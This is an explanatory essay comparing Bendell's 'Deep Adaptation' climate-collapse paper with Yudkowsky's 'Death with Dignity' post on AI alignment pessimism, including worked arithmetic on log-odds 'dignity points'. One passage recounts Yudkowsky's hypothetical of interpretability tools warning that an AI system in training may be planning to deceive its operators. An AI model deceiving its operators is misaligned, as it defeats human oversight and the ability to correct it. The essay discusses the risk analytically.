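# Accepting likely failure: Deep Adaptation (2018) and MIRI's "Death with Dignity" (2022)

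## The two texts and the movements they addressed

"Deep Adaptation" and "death with dignity" are two proposals for how people should work against a catastrophe they no longer expect to prevent. Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, made the first in a July 2018 paper for his own profession. He wrote that climate change would cause society to collapse within his readers' lifetimes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made the second in an April 2022 online post. He told people working on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that humanity would almost certainly fail to control the systems it was building, and would die as a result. Both men asked their readers to keep working without counting on success. This may be called an acceptance stance, which means treating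 failure as the expected outcome and deciding how to act in that light. Critics of both men have called it defeatism.

### Climate policy and the corporate sustainability profession

Climate policy has two main branches. Mitigation limits climate change, mainly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions but also by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Adaptation adjusts to the effects, for instance through flood defences, planning laws and irrigation. Bendell (2018) writes in *Deep Adaptation* that activists and policymakers long regarded talk of adaptation as a distraction from cutting emissions. He dates the change to 2010, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, began to give adaptation more attention. Five years later, the states negotiating the Paris Agreement adopted a global goal on adaptation.

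Adaptation in this official sense assumes that society keeps functioning while it makes changes such as raising sea walls. Bendell used the word without that assumption. By collapse he meant an uneven ending of people's normal ways of feeding, housing and protecting themselves, and of finding pleasure, identity and meaning. His "deep" adaptation starts from collapse, and he organised it around four questions about what to keep, let go of, bring back and make peace with.

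Bendell wrote "Deep Adaptation" for people in corporate sustainability. These managers, consultants, campaigners and business-school academics try to reduce environmental damage by working with companies. They set standards, certify products, publish sustainability reports and broker partnerships between firms and charities. Bendell had spent two decades among them, writing books and teaching MBA students that business could help to repair the environment, according to a 2026 profile in the environmental magazine Grist. One of his examples, from his time working for the conservation charity WWF, shows what had disillusioned him. WWF aimed for all wood products imported into Britain to come from sustainable forests by 1995. The aim became "well-managed" forests by 2000, and then, Bendell writes, the organisation quietly forgot its targets.

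In 2017 Jem Bendell took unpaid leave to read recent climate research. He had not reviewed the science since he was a student at Cambridge in 1994, and he is not a climate scientist, as he noted in a later edition of the paper. He came back convinced that his field rested on the false premise that societies could still slow climate change, or respond to it well enough, to sustain their present way of life.

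Many of the people who took up the paper came from outside that field. Also in 2018, British activists founded Extinction Rebellion, a movement that uses civil disobedience to demand faster action. Its members blocked roads and occupied museums in theatrical protests. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Scientists' Warning, 2020), a critique of Bendell, scientists who belonged to the movement described its goal as a rapid and equitable halt to greenhouse gas emissions and biodiversity loss. That is a programme of mitigation, so its supporters had reason to dislike a forecast of inevitable collapse. Yet the movement's motto was "Hope dies, Action begins", according to *Against deep adaptation (for geo-communism) in critiquing Jem Bendell* (PESA Agora, 2020). Bendell told Grist he was very surprised that some of his British readers had left their jobs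 to join.

### How Bendell's paper appeared

Bendell had introduced the phrase "deep adaptation" in a keynote lecture about two years before the paper, and community groups in Peterborough and Newcastle had already used it. He submitted the paper to the *Sustainability Accounting, Management and Policy Journal*, for which he had recently guest-edited an issue. Its two anonymous reviewers asked for major changes. He refused, calling the main requests either impossible or inappropriate. He argued that he could not build on existing scholarship about the consequences of a global collapse because he had found none in management studies, though he later acknowledged that other fields had a literature on collapse that he had not known about. He thought it inappropriate to ask him to avoid disheartening his readers.

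That second complaint became the public explanation for the rejection. In his release notice of 26 July 2018, *the study on collapse they thought you should not*, Bendell (2018) led with the emotional objection, quoting a reviewer who wondered about the effects "of presenting a scenario for the future as inevitable reality". The letter to the journal's editor that he printed below the notice also describes ordinary academic objections. One reviewer could not tell which literature the paper contributed to, found nothing new in it and thought its language unscholarly. The other doubted that the long presentation of climate data supported the core argument. Bendell's own extracts are the only public record of what the reviewers wrote.

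The university's Institute for Leadership and Sustainability released the paper on 27 July 2018 as the second of its Occasional Papers. The institute normally issues such papers to collect comments before they are submitted to a journal, but this one came out after the rejection, and Bendell resigned from the journal's editorial team in the same letter. Because of this timing, critics call the paper self-published, and the university's repository lists it as "Unpublished". Bendell counted more than half a million downloads in the first year. According to Inside Climate News' *In Deep Adaptation’s Focus on Societal Collapse, a Hopeful Call to Action*, Mark Alan Hughes, who directs an energy policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, was assigning it for the first day of his introductory course by September 2021.

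Bendell issued a revised edition of "Deep Adaptation" on 27 July 2020. In it he corrected some of the climate science and stated that the paper does not prove that collapse is inevitable, though he still personally concluded that it is.

### AI alignment, MIRI and LessWrong

AI alignment is the problem of making a highly capable AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. The problem arises because developers train a modern system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A system can score well without having the aims its developers wanted, and they may discover this only once it is powerful enough to act on its own. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work.

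According to MIRI's account of its history, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what he then called the "Friendly AI" problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building a community of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to human survival. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and then shifted effort from public outreach to mathematical research.

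In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of which it kept unpublished as a matter of policy. The researchers hoped to find a technical foundation for AI that people could understand well enough to align and that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment developers use to train today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, the executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Money was not the obstacle, as MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had received so much support that it held no formal winter fundraiser.

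In the 2020 statement, MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the old programme, but MIRI still described itself as searching for plans that "may yet have a shot at working".

Much of the discussion around this work takes place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of essays Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* traces the roots of AI safety to the forum's "no-nonsense culture". That culture includes putting numbers on beliefs and revising them as evidence arrives. Soares, for example, put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent. People in the field also estimate the probability that AI will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction, which they call their "p(doom)". These figures are hard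 to compare because people may count different outcomes, such as only extinction or any permanent loss of human control, and may have different dates in mind. The expression has spread nonetheless. MIRI reports that in 2023 Chuck Schumer, the majority leader of the United States Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom).

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in AI safety. Dahlgren notes that most people in the field hold more moderate views, so Yudkowsky's post addressed a community that shared his concern but mostly not his forecast.

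### How Yudkowsky's post appeared

He had used a similar phrase some months before. In early September 2021 he held an online question-and-answer session with invited participants who wrote anonymously, and MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on its blog on 11 November. One participant asked how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he could dictate their work. He answered that he did not know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the remaining option was to prepare for some unforeseen "miracle", meaning that he was wrong about some part of the situation and the truth was more favourable. He said this preparation probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he thought most likely.

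Another participant asked what that would involve in practice. Yudkowsky mentioned persuading more AI companies to keep their research secret, and having national security officials explain to their foreign counterparts how dangerous it would be to steal and run AGI code. He was not sure either could be done. In the transcript that MIRI published, he had less to offer on alignment research itself, asking what others were supposed to do "when I'm not sure what to try there myself". He also added a preface after the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that pessimism about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, since people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it.

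Yudkowsky posted the full statement on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, under a title announcing a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that those who cared should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He proposed measuring dignity in "dignity points", tied to the odds of human survival.

Yudkowsky deliberately used the April Fool's Day date to let readers dismiss the post as a joke. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is one. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then suggests that the post previews what he might have to say later. When pressed, he tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. He meant the forecast seriously. He had given the same one in the September session, and MIRI later quoted his words from that session as an expression of its own view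 when it summarised its outlook for 2021 and 2022, the years before it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

### "Dying with dignity" in ordinary use

Outside this debate, "death with dignity" is used in medicine and law. Doctors and hospice staff use it when a terminally ill patient dies with their pain under control, in a place of their choosing, and without treatments that can no longer help. Campaigners for assisted dying also use it. Oregon voters approved a Death with Dignity Act in 1994, which allows an adult whom doctors expect to die within six months to obtain a prescription for a lethal drug, and a leading British campaign group is called Dignity in Dying. In both uses, the outcome is settled, the patient has stopped seeking a cure, and dignity concerns how they die.

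Yudkowsky kept the composure and honesty about the prognosis that "death with dignity" implies in a hospice, but not the end of treatment. The first question he asks himself in the post is whether the phrase means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless battle, and he answers, "Don't be ridiculous." In his usage, people earn dignity by making survival more likely, which in a hospice would mean continuing to look for a cure. Readers who assume the ordinary meaning will understand nearly the opposite of what he defined, and commenters objected to the connotation from the start.

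### What the two texts have in common

Two weeks after releasing his paper, Bendell (2018), too, answered "No" in *dialogue on deep adaptation* to the question of whether he was implying that people should give up trying to fight climate change. He also cited a terminal diagnosis as one of the losses that can give people a new way of seeing themselves and the world.

Bendell expected a less severe failure than Yudkowsky, who expected nobody to survive. Bendell described collapse as inevitable, catastrophe as probable and human extinction as only possible, so on his account there would be survivors to look after.

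There is no known evidence that either text influenced the other. Bendell wrote first, and Yudkowsky mentions neither him nor climate change in the post. No known author has compared the two texts. Dahlgren comes closest, finding an "uncanny resemblance" between the public debates about AI safety and climate change, with prophets of doomsday and corporate culprits in both, but compares the debates in general rather than these texts.

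## How Deep Adaptation moves from a forecast to four questions

Bendell argues in "Deep Adaptation" that the climate is changing faster than official forecasts predicted, that the disruption will cause societies to collapse, and that people who accept this should reconsider their work and their lives. He then offers a few questions to help them do so. He devotes many pages and dozens of citations to the climate evidence, but only a few paragraphs to the claim that climate disruption will cause collapse.

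### The climate evidence

Bendell relied mainly on measurements made since 2014. He looked beyond the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) because he thought it had a record of underestimating the pace of change. He looked for "non-linear" change, which does not proceed at a steady rate. Accelerating change matters to his argument because warming could set off processes that cause more warming, and the planet may then go on heating even after people cut emissions.

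In 2018 Bendell too quickly equated non-linear change with "runaway climate change", since a process can speed up and later slow down. He acknowledged this in the 2020 revision but still thought it reasonable to regard such large processes as unstoppable. He added a 2019 article by Timothy Lenton and colleagues on tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. From it he counted nine that already showed signs of activity.

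Bendell's most dramatic figures come from the Arctic. Land temperatures there in 2016 were 2.0°C above the average for 1981 to 2010, and the area of September sea ice had shrunk by about 13 per cent per decade since 1980. Ice reflects sunlight while open water absorbs it, so losing ice adds to the warming. Bendell cited a calculation that this effect already equalled a quarter of the warming influence of thirty years of carbon dioxide. He also cited Peter Wadhams, a British sea-ice specialist, who expected an ice-free Arctic summer within a few years and thought it would increase the warming from human carbon dioxide by half. In 2018 Bendell wrote that this forecast alone made the IPCC's calculations redundant. In 2020 he noted that some scientists expected a smaller effect, and wrote that the calculations were redundant if Wadhams was right.

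Atmospheric methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, rose by about 0.5 parts per billion a year early in the century and by 10 a year in 2014 and 2015. Bendell worried most about methane frozen beneath the Arctic seabed. In 2010, Natalia Shakhova and colleagues had warned of a release that could heat the atmosphere by more than 5°C within a few years. A 2017 review by Carolyn Ruppel and John Kessler found no evidence to support predicting such a release. Bendell objected that there were too few sensors at sea for anyone to be sure. The lack of sensors is a fair reason for uncertainty, but it does not make a large release more likely. In 2018 he relied instead on figures from a website called Arctic News, from which he inferred that the extra methane was coming from the oceans. He cut that passage in 2020.

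The figures on harvests matter most for the forecast of collapse, because Bendell expected hunger to lead to crime and conflict. He reported that climate change had slowed the growth of crop yields by 1 to 2 per cent per decade. One study he cited projected that by the end of this century China's yields would fall by about 36 per cent for rice, 18 per cent for wheat and 45 per cent for maize. Another projected that India would lose 6 to 23 per cent of its wheat yield by the 2050s. Bendell expected massive damage to agriculture sooner, within twenty years, and for that earlier date he relied on polar temperatures and changing weather patterns.

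Finally, he argued that nobody was going to stop this in time. Emissions had risen by 2 per cent in 2017, and economies change slowly. Wadhams estimated that the use of machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air would have needed to grow two-million-fold within two years. Bendell was more hopeful about restoring soils, forests and seagrass. He calculated that converting a tenth of the world's grazing and fodder land to one form of rotational grazing could absorb a quarter of current emissions. But he thought the warming already under way would damage ecosystems and limit what such methods could achieve.

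### From a disrupted climate to a collapsed society

All this evidence concerns ice, gases, oceans and crops. To predict collapse from it, Bendell also needed to show how failing harvests would break governments, power grids and trade, and why societies would not adjust in time. He gave some reasons to doubt that societies would adjust, such as that inventors and investors had lately put their ingenuity into consumer goods and finance. He said much less about how the breakdown would happen. He wrote in 2018 that evidence was "mounting" that the effects would be catastrophic for his readers' own societies, and then described collapse in the second person: the taps run dry, you depend on neighbours for food and warmth, you become malnourished, and you fear being killed before you starve.

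He explained that he chose these words to stop readers from treating the subject as theoretical. They make clear what he meant by collapse, but the description begins "With the power down", and he does not explain why the power is down. In his conclusions he wrote that "recent research" pointed to disruptions of the basic functioning of societies, including rich countries, within ten years, but he cited no study for that figure.

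In the 2020 edition, Bendell directed readers to "collapsology", a field associated with the French-language writers Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens. Its practitioners study how failures in farming, finance, public health and politics can trigger one another, which is the link he had left out. He did not work their findings into his argument. He also reported that people in the field think nobody can prove whether a system as complex as a society will collapse. He wrote that his own conclusion rested on an overview of social, economic and political factors that he had "not yet published", so readers still could not examine the reasoning behind the paper's best-known claim.

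### Inevitable, probable, possible

Bendell found that people on social media described the future in three main ways. Some expected the economic and social system to collapse, which need not mean an end to all law, order and shared values. Others expected a catastrophe too unpredictable for anyone to plan a way through to a tolerable life. A smaller group expected human extinction. Bendell cited the writer Guy McPherson for this last view. McPherson thought that methane from the seabed would cause societies to collapse so fast that abandoned nuclear power stations would melt down.

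Bendell attached no percentages to his grades of inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction. He wrote that he had "chosen to interpret" the information this way, just after remarking that people pick a scenario according to the story they want to live with and that nobody is immune to this. His three grades are therefore not estimates of probability in the usual sense. In 2020 he distanced himself further from predictions of extinction. He described McPherson as unusual among scientists, said he had found no evidence for or against the claim about power stations, and added that he did not currently agree with people who expected extinction within a few years.

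The revision softened the main claim in several other places. The 2018 wordings below come from a copy-edited version from December of that year. In the original July abstract, Bendell also called collapse "now inevitable" without qualification.

| Point | 2018 text | July 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the paper | To help readers face "an inevitable near-term social collapse" | To help them face "what I believe to be an inevitable near-term societal collapse" |
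| Premise of the agenda | Collapse "is now inevitable" | Collapse "is now likely, inevitable or already unfolding" |
| Proof | No statement | The paper "does not prove the inevitability of such collapse" |
| Future climate change | "disruptive and uncontrollable" | "disruptive and probably uncontrollable" |
| Seabed methane | "we are about to play Russian Roulette" | "we might be about to play Russian Roulette" |
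| Questions for readers | Three | Four |
| Cutting emissions | "more critical than ever" | "more critical than ever" |

Bendell did not make these changes everywhere. In the 2020 edition he still writes that deep adaptation takes "the inevitability of societal collapse" as its starting point, which contradicts the new abstract. The abstract's broader premise is more useful because people who think collapse is only likely can take part without accepting a certainty that Bendell admits he has not established.

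### The invitation to rethink one's work

Bendell told sustainability professionals that the paper might help their field "as much by subtraction as by addition". He wanted them to step back, ask "what if" the analysis was true, allow themselves to grieve, and then find new ways of being and acting. Much of the paper is about why his colleagues avoided the subject, which he attributed to denial. He expected some readers would need to leave a job or even a career.

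Bendell advised researchers who stayed in universities to ask how the work they read might help communities prepare for collapse. When planning their own research, they should ask what they would want to know if they did not believe that existing organisations could absorb climate concerns gradually. He had already given up research on corporate sustainability and begun to work on leadership, political communication and local currencies. The work he thought needed doing included courses in self-sufficiency, small-scale production of drugs such as aspirin, support for refugees, and plans for securing nuclear sites when a society breaks down.

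How much of this follows depends on the strength of the forecast. A one-in-ten chance of collapse would be enough to justify working out how to make aspirin locally or secure a nuclear plant, just as a small risk of fire justifies buying insurance. But giving up a career in emissions policy makes sense only for someone who is fairly confident that the career can no longer achieve its purpose, or who has found something clearly more useful to do.

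### Resilience, relinquishment, restoration and reconciliation

Bendell called his proposal an agenda but declined to turn it into a plan, because he thought a detailed plan would assume that people could manage the situation, and he did not believe they could. He posed questions instead, to give people a way to keep talking. In *The 5Rs of Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2025) recalls that conversations about collapse used to end abruptly when someone objected that "we will have nothing to work towards".

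In the paper, resilience means a society's capacity to adapt "so as to survive with valued norms and behaviours". The question is how people can keep what they really want to keep. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes a resilient system as one that copes with change and continues to develop, but Bendell thought the emphasis on development was unhelpful if material progress was about to end. He preferred the psychological sense, in which a person who recovers from a loss may emerge with a different identity and priorities. The paper contains no concrete examples of what to keep, but in the 2025 essay he suggested community, care, rights, solidarity and meaning.

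Relinquishment means letting go of assets, behaviours and beliefs where keeping them could make matters worse. Bendell's examples are withdrawing from coastlines, closing vulnerable industrial facilities and giving up the expectation of certain kinds of consumption. He departs furthest from ordinary talk of resilience here, because he asks people to give some things up before they are forced to. In 2017 the organisers of an environmental festival in Peterborough devoted a whole day to relinquishment.

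Restoration means recovering attitudes and ways of living that fossil-fuelled civilisation has worn away. The question is what people can bring back to help with the difficulties ahead. Bendell suggested letting landscapes grow wild so that they need less management, eating seasonally, rediscovering non-electronic games, and producing more within the community.

Bendell added a fourth question, reconciliation, in a January 2019 blog post and included it in the 2020 edition of the paper. The question is what and whom people can make peace with "as we face our mutual mortality". He explained that people do not know whether their efforts will make a difference, but do know that life will become more stressful, and that they may do harm if they act from suppressed panic. He had seen what he later called a "fear-based rush" among some people who had come to expect collapse. He gave no practical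 example of reconciliation in the paper. The Deep Adaptation Forum, the network he founded in 2019, adopted all four questions. In *The Four R's*, its members also recommend connecting with other people as the best way to cope with the emotions the subject brings up.

Two people who accept the same forecast can answer these open questions in opposite ways. In *How do we wish to live in a fragmenting world?*, Bendell (2026) describes people who dropped everything and moved house, and others who carried on as before with more awareness and gratitude. He offers no rule for choosing between these responses, or for settling a dispute when one resident wants to give up what another most wants to keep.

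### An illustration: a town on an eroding coast

As an illustration that does not come from Bendell, imagine a town of a few thousand people on a soft cliff that loses a metre or two each year, with a row of houses near the edge, a small harbour, a clinic, and a fuel depot on low ground. Under an ordinary adaptation plan, engineers would forecast the erosion, and the council would compare the cost of a sea wall with the value of the property behind it. Where the wall cost too much, officials might move people inland and compensate them. Everyone would assume that the national government, the electricity grid, insurers and food suppliers would still be there in thirty years.

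A council using Bendell's questions would drop that assumption. Residents discussing what they most wanted to keep might name the clinic, their fishing skills and the way neighbours look after one another, rather than their houses. They would then try to move whole streets together, and give the clinic a stock of medicines and its own power supply.

When considering what to let go of, the residents would probably decide to leave the cliff earlier than the engineers advised, while they could still get fuel, machinery and public money for the move. If there may be no contractor to clean up the fuel depot later, the town should empty it now, because an abandoned depot could poison the harbour. An ordinary planner, who expects a contractor to be available, can wait until the sea comes closer. Residents might also stop expecting to rebuild the promenade after every storm.

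For restoration, the town might let a salt marsh re-form in front of the low ground. Many ordinary planners would do the same, because a marsh weakens waves and costs less to maintain than a wall. Bendell (2026), in *Why Regenerativity Matters to a Changing Climate, and Beyond*, similarly suggests that communities on warmer coasts could revive mangroves instead of only building higher sea walls. The town would go further than most planners by also bringing back vegetable plots, boat repair and a local fish market, in case deliveries stopped.

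An ordinary plan would include public consultation and compensation payments, but it would cover reconciliation the least of the four questions. Families losing their homes would need to make peace with their new inland neighbors. The town might hold a ceremony for a churchyard it could not move. People would have to accept that the new settlement might fail too.

Several of these choices would be sensible even if society never collapsed. The marsh would still protect the low ground, and a clinic with its own power would be useful in any storm. Others would harm the town if the forecast were wrong, such as refusing a sea wall that would have held or giving up tourist income twenty years early. The questions alone do not help a council tell the two kinds apart, because it would also need an estimate of how likely collapse is, and when. In *Because It's Not a Drill*, a paper for a European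 Commission conference, Bendell (2019) wanted adaptation to go beyond "mere adjustments" to the existing economy and infrastructure. The further a town goes beyond such adjustments, the more it could lose if his forecast is wrong.

### Whether the paper tells people to stop cutting emissions

In both the 2018 and 2020 editions, Bendell supports continued efforts to cut emissions. Early in the paper he calls it "essential" to maintain and expand them. In his conclusions he writes that ambitious work on reducing emissions and drawing carbon from the air is "more critical than ever", and calls for new action on methane. He also wants a massive campaign to transform farming and restore ecosystems.

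His reason for continuing is that nobody can fully know where the point of no return lies until after the event. This fits badly with his main claim that collapse is inevitable, because the climate evidence cannot establish that if people cannot know whether they have passed that point. In the same passage he compares climate policy to walking up a landslide that has already begun, which makes the effort look futile. His graded position could reconcile these statements. If collapse is certain but catastrophe only probable and extinction only possible, cutting emissions could still prevent the worse outcomes. The paper would have been clearer if he had made that argument explicitly.

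His practical advice also directs effort away from mitigation. None of the four questions is about emissions, although a town might answer the one on relinquishment by giving up fossil fuels. He calls carbon trading "largely useless" and the reformist approach to sustainable development redundant. The new work he recommends is mostly preparation for breakdown. Someone who followed the paper closely would support deep cuts in emissions but might spend little time working for them. In 2026 he still called for "urgent emissions reductions", and now also for restoring forests and oceans, which he says cool the planet by seeding clouds.

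### From inevitable collapse to collapse under way

Bendell continued the project with a 2021 anthology, *Deep Adaptation*, which he edited with the philosopher Rupert Read. The first chapter is new and discusses what climate science can and cannot show, and the second reprints the 2018 paper (Bendell and Read, 2021). The third, by Servigne, Stevens and two colleagues, discusses reasons for anticipating collapse, a step that Bendell had passed over in 2018. The book also has a section on psychological change. According to Bendell's *A life changed by collapse (mine)* (2024), the Earth-system scientist Will Steffen called the framework a helpful way to seek transformation. The climate scientist Michael Mann, however, rejected Bendell's reading of the science.

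Two years later, Bendell made a longer case of his own in *Breaking Together* (2023). Seven chapters cover economic, monetary, energy, biosphere, climate, food and societal collapse. Climate change is now one cause among several, alongside debt, the limits of farming and dependence on fossil fuels. The next six chapters, on freedom, set out a politics he calls "ecolibertarian". He distrusts governments and corporations that use an environmental emergency to extend their control, and wants communities to take back power over money, land and food. This led to a fifth question, on reclamation, about what people can take back from dominant systems and beliefs.

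He also retracted the word "inevitable", but in favor of a stronger claim, not the weaker one his critics wanted. In Resilience's *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable…* (2023), he said he had been wrong because collapse had already begun when he concluded it was inevitable.

Bendell also changed what he means by collapse and when he thinks it begins. *The Deep Adaptation Framework* (Bendell, 2026) defines collapse as an irrecoverable decline, however slow, and places its beginning around 2015. Most people, he writes, will experience it as a rising cost of living, whereas the 2018 paper described dry taps and violent deaths. The new definition is also harder to test. In 2018 Bendell expected disruption to the basic functioning of societies in less than ten years, so readers can judge that forecast in 2028. Nobody can confirm that a decline is irrecoverable until long afterwards,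 and Bendell treats improvements, such as a recent slight recovery in some development indicators in Africa and Latin America, as an easing within a longer decline. But the new definition suits the questions better. Bendell argues that people who picture collapse as a sudden future event may put off acting, while a slow collapse already under way gives them reason to start now.

By April 2026 the framework had six questions. The sixth, on regeneration, is about what or whom people can nurture out of love of life. Bendell added it partly because the earlier questions drew little attention to the natural world, and he declared the set complete. The wording of the reconciliation question had also changed, from making peace in the face of "our mutual mortality" to making peace "to lessen suffering". By then Bendell had resigned his professorship and was living in Bali, where he had founded an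 organic farm and farm school.

Bendell remains active in public life. In September 2025 he gave what he called his first explicitly political speech, in the English town of Stroud, in favour of citizens' ownership of public assets. In a later post he warned people in collapse-aware communities against becoming attached to stories about collapse, and wondered whether he had done so himself. Still, he expects less of politics than he once did. *What We Grieve* (Bendell, 2026), a list of losses published in October, includes the loss of faith in "sacrificial action and mass mobilisation" as a way to bring about lasting change.

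## How "death with dignity" replaces survival with odds

Yudkowsky asked his readers to judge their work by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival, rather than by whether it would save humanity. He measured the improvement in "dignity points", and doubling the odds earns the same number of points however low they are. Bendell gave his readers questions but no comparable way to score their answers.

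### Why doubling a tiny chance feels worthless

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving AGI was so small that it rounded to zero, and he saw that this made it hard to stay motivated. People usually judge a project by how much it raises the chance of success. Even an excellent project adds almost nothing to a chance that is near zero, and he wrote that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%".

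Yudkowsky had in mind an S-shaped graph that he called the logistic success curve. The horizontal axis is the quality of humanity's preparations, and the vertical axis is the probability of survival. The curve is almost flat on the left, where the preparations are hopelessly inadequate. It climbs steeply in the middle and flattens again on the right, where success is nearly assured. People in the middle can see their work raise the probability, but on the far left, which he called the "basement" of the curve, even large improvements in preparation barely change it.

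Yudkowsky did not say how small he thought the chance of survival was, and one reader could not tell whether he meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, replied that the zero was obviously not literal. Bensinger took it to mean a chance so low that people could make a lot of progress and still not reach 10 per cent, but he would have been shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. In *AGI Ruin*, a longer statement of the same pessimism published later in 2022, Yudkowsky writes that he considers none of the difficulties impossible for human scientists, given a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He expected them to fail because their first critical attempt would have to work, before anyone had discovered the simple, robust methods that a textbook from the future would contain.

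### What an ignored warning is worth

Yudkowsky's main example is Chris Olah's work on interpretability, or transparency, which studies the numbers inside neural networks to find out what the networks are computing. At its current pace, Yudkowsky wrote, the research would at best let someone at the AI company DeepMind warn that a system twenty days into its training might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, and the staff would have no answer, because knowing that a system may be planning to kill you does not tell you how to build one that won't. The managers would carry on because the warning might be mistaken and competitors were close behind, and the warning sign would soon disappear.

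The research in this story does not help anyone survive, but Yudkowsky thought some versions of it were better than others. In the worst version, nobody tries to detect the danger. It is better if people try to adapt Olah's methods to the new system but run out of time because its data come in a slightly different format. It is better still, and in his words "a better look on our tombstone", if the managers hear the warning and find reasonable-sounding grounds for going ahead.

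For Yudkowsky, dignity was partly a matter of honour, as the tombstone suggests, and partly a way to prepare for the "miracle" he had spoken of in September 2021. If one came, only people who had already prepared, for example by building tools for detecting deception, could take advantage of it. He warned against counting on such luck, and compared it to rocketry, where an engineer's misunderstanding usually makes the rocket explode sooner rather than reach its target on half the fuel.

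A warning that managers were certain to ignore might seem honourable, but it would not improve the odds of survival, so it would earn no dignity by Yudkowsky's definition. The research earns some only because the managers might heed it or the tools might have another use. Applying his measure strictly means asking how likely the managers are to listen and what they could do if they did.

### Counting in bits

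Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. A 20 per cent chance of survival, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. For a probability of survival p, the log odds in base 2 are:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

The unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky defined a dignity point as one bit.

At a survival probability of 0.1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 999. One more bit doubles them to 2 to 999, or about 0.2 per cent. At 50 per cent the odds are 1 to 1, and one more bit makes them 2 to 1, or 66.7 per cent. Going from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent requires multiplying the odds by 999. This takes about ten bits, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024.

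| Survival before | Log odds in bits | Survival after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky loosely described one bit of dignity as a doubling of the chance of survival. This is nearly right when the chance is tiny, but not when it is larger, because a bit is a doubling of the odds. Going from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the chance but multiplies the odds by six, which is about 2.6 bits.

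The case for measuring progress in bits is clearest when several projects build on one another. Suppose ten projects each double the odds of survival, whatever the others do, so that each scores one bit. If the probability of survival starts at 0.1 per cent, the first project to finish adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds about 17 points. Measured in percentage points, the first project looks almost worthless next to the tenth, though they contributed equally and could have finished in any order.

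Yudkowsky admitted that enough bits would mean humanity survived, but he told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits while bad news made the situation worse. Even without the bad news, four bits would raise a 0.1 per cent chance to only 1.6 per cent.

He therefore wanted people to attach their feelings to something they could achieve. Someone who expects extinction will never feel successful if success means survival, but every useful piece of work can improve the odds a little. He added that a person who earns humanity one dignity point dies with a hundred of their own. This doesn't follow from the formula, which applies to humanity's odds and not to an individual's merit, but it shows that he meant the points as encouragement as well as measurement.

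### When bits and survival rank projects differently

When people agree on the current chance of survival and know how much each project would raise it, measuring progress in bits of log odds changes only how large the progress feels, not which project is better. This is because log odds rise whenever the probability rises. For example, a project that would raise the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent ranks above one that would raise it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent on either measure.

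The measures can disagree when people are unsure how bad the situation is and average the bits over the possibilities. Suppose a researcher gives 90 per cent credence to a grim view, in which the chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent to a hopeful view, in which it is 50 per cent. Project A adds one bit if the grim view is correct. Project B adds half a bit if the hopeful view is correct, raising the chance of survival from 50 to 58.6 per cent. Each project adds nothing if the other view is correct.

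| Way of scoring | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in bits across the two views | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gain in overall survival, in percentage points | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Gain in the log odds of overall survival, in bits | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Project A scores eighteen times as many bits on average, but Project B raises the probability of survival by over nine times as much. Before either project, the researcher's overall estimate of survival is 5.09 per cent, and 5 percentage points of that come from the hopeful view. Averaging bits hides this because it counts doubling tiny odds the same as doubling even odds. The researcher can avoid the problem by combining the two views into one probability before converting it to log odds. Project B then comes out ahead again, as the last row of the table shows.

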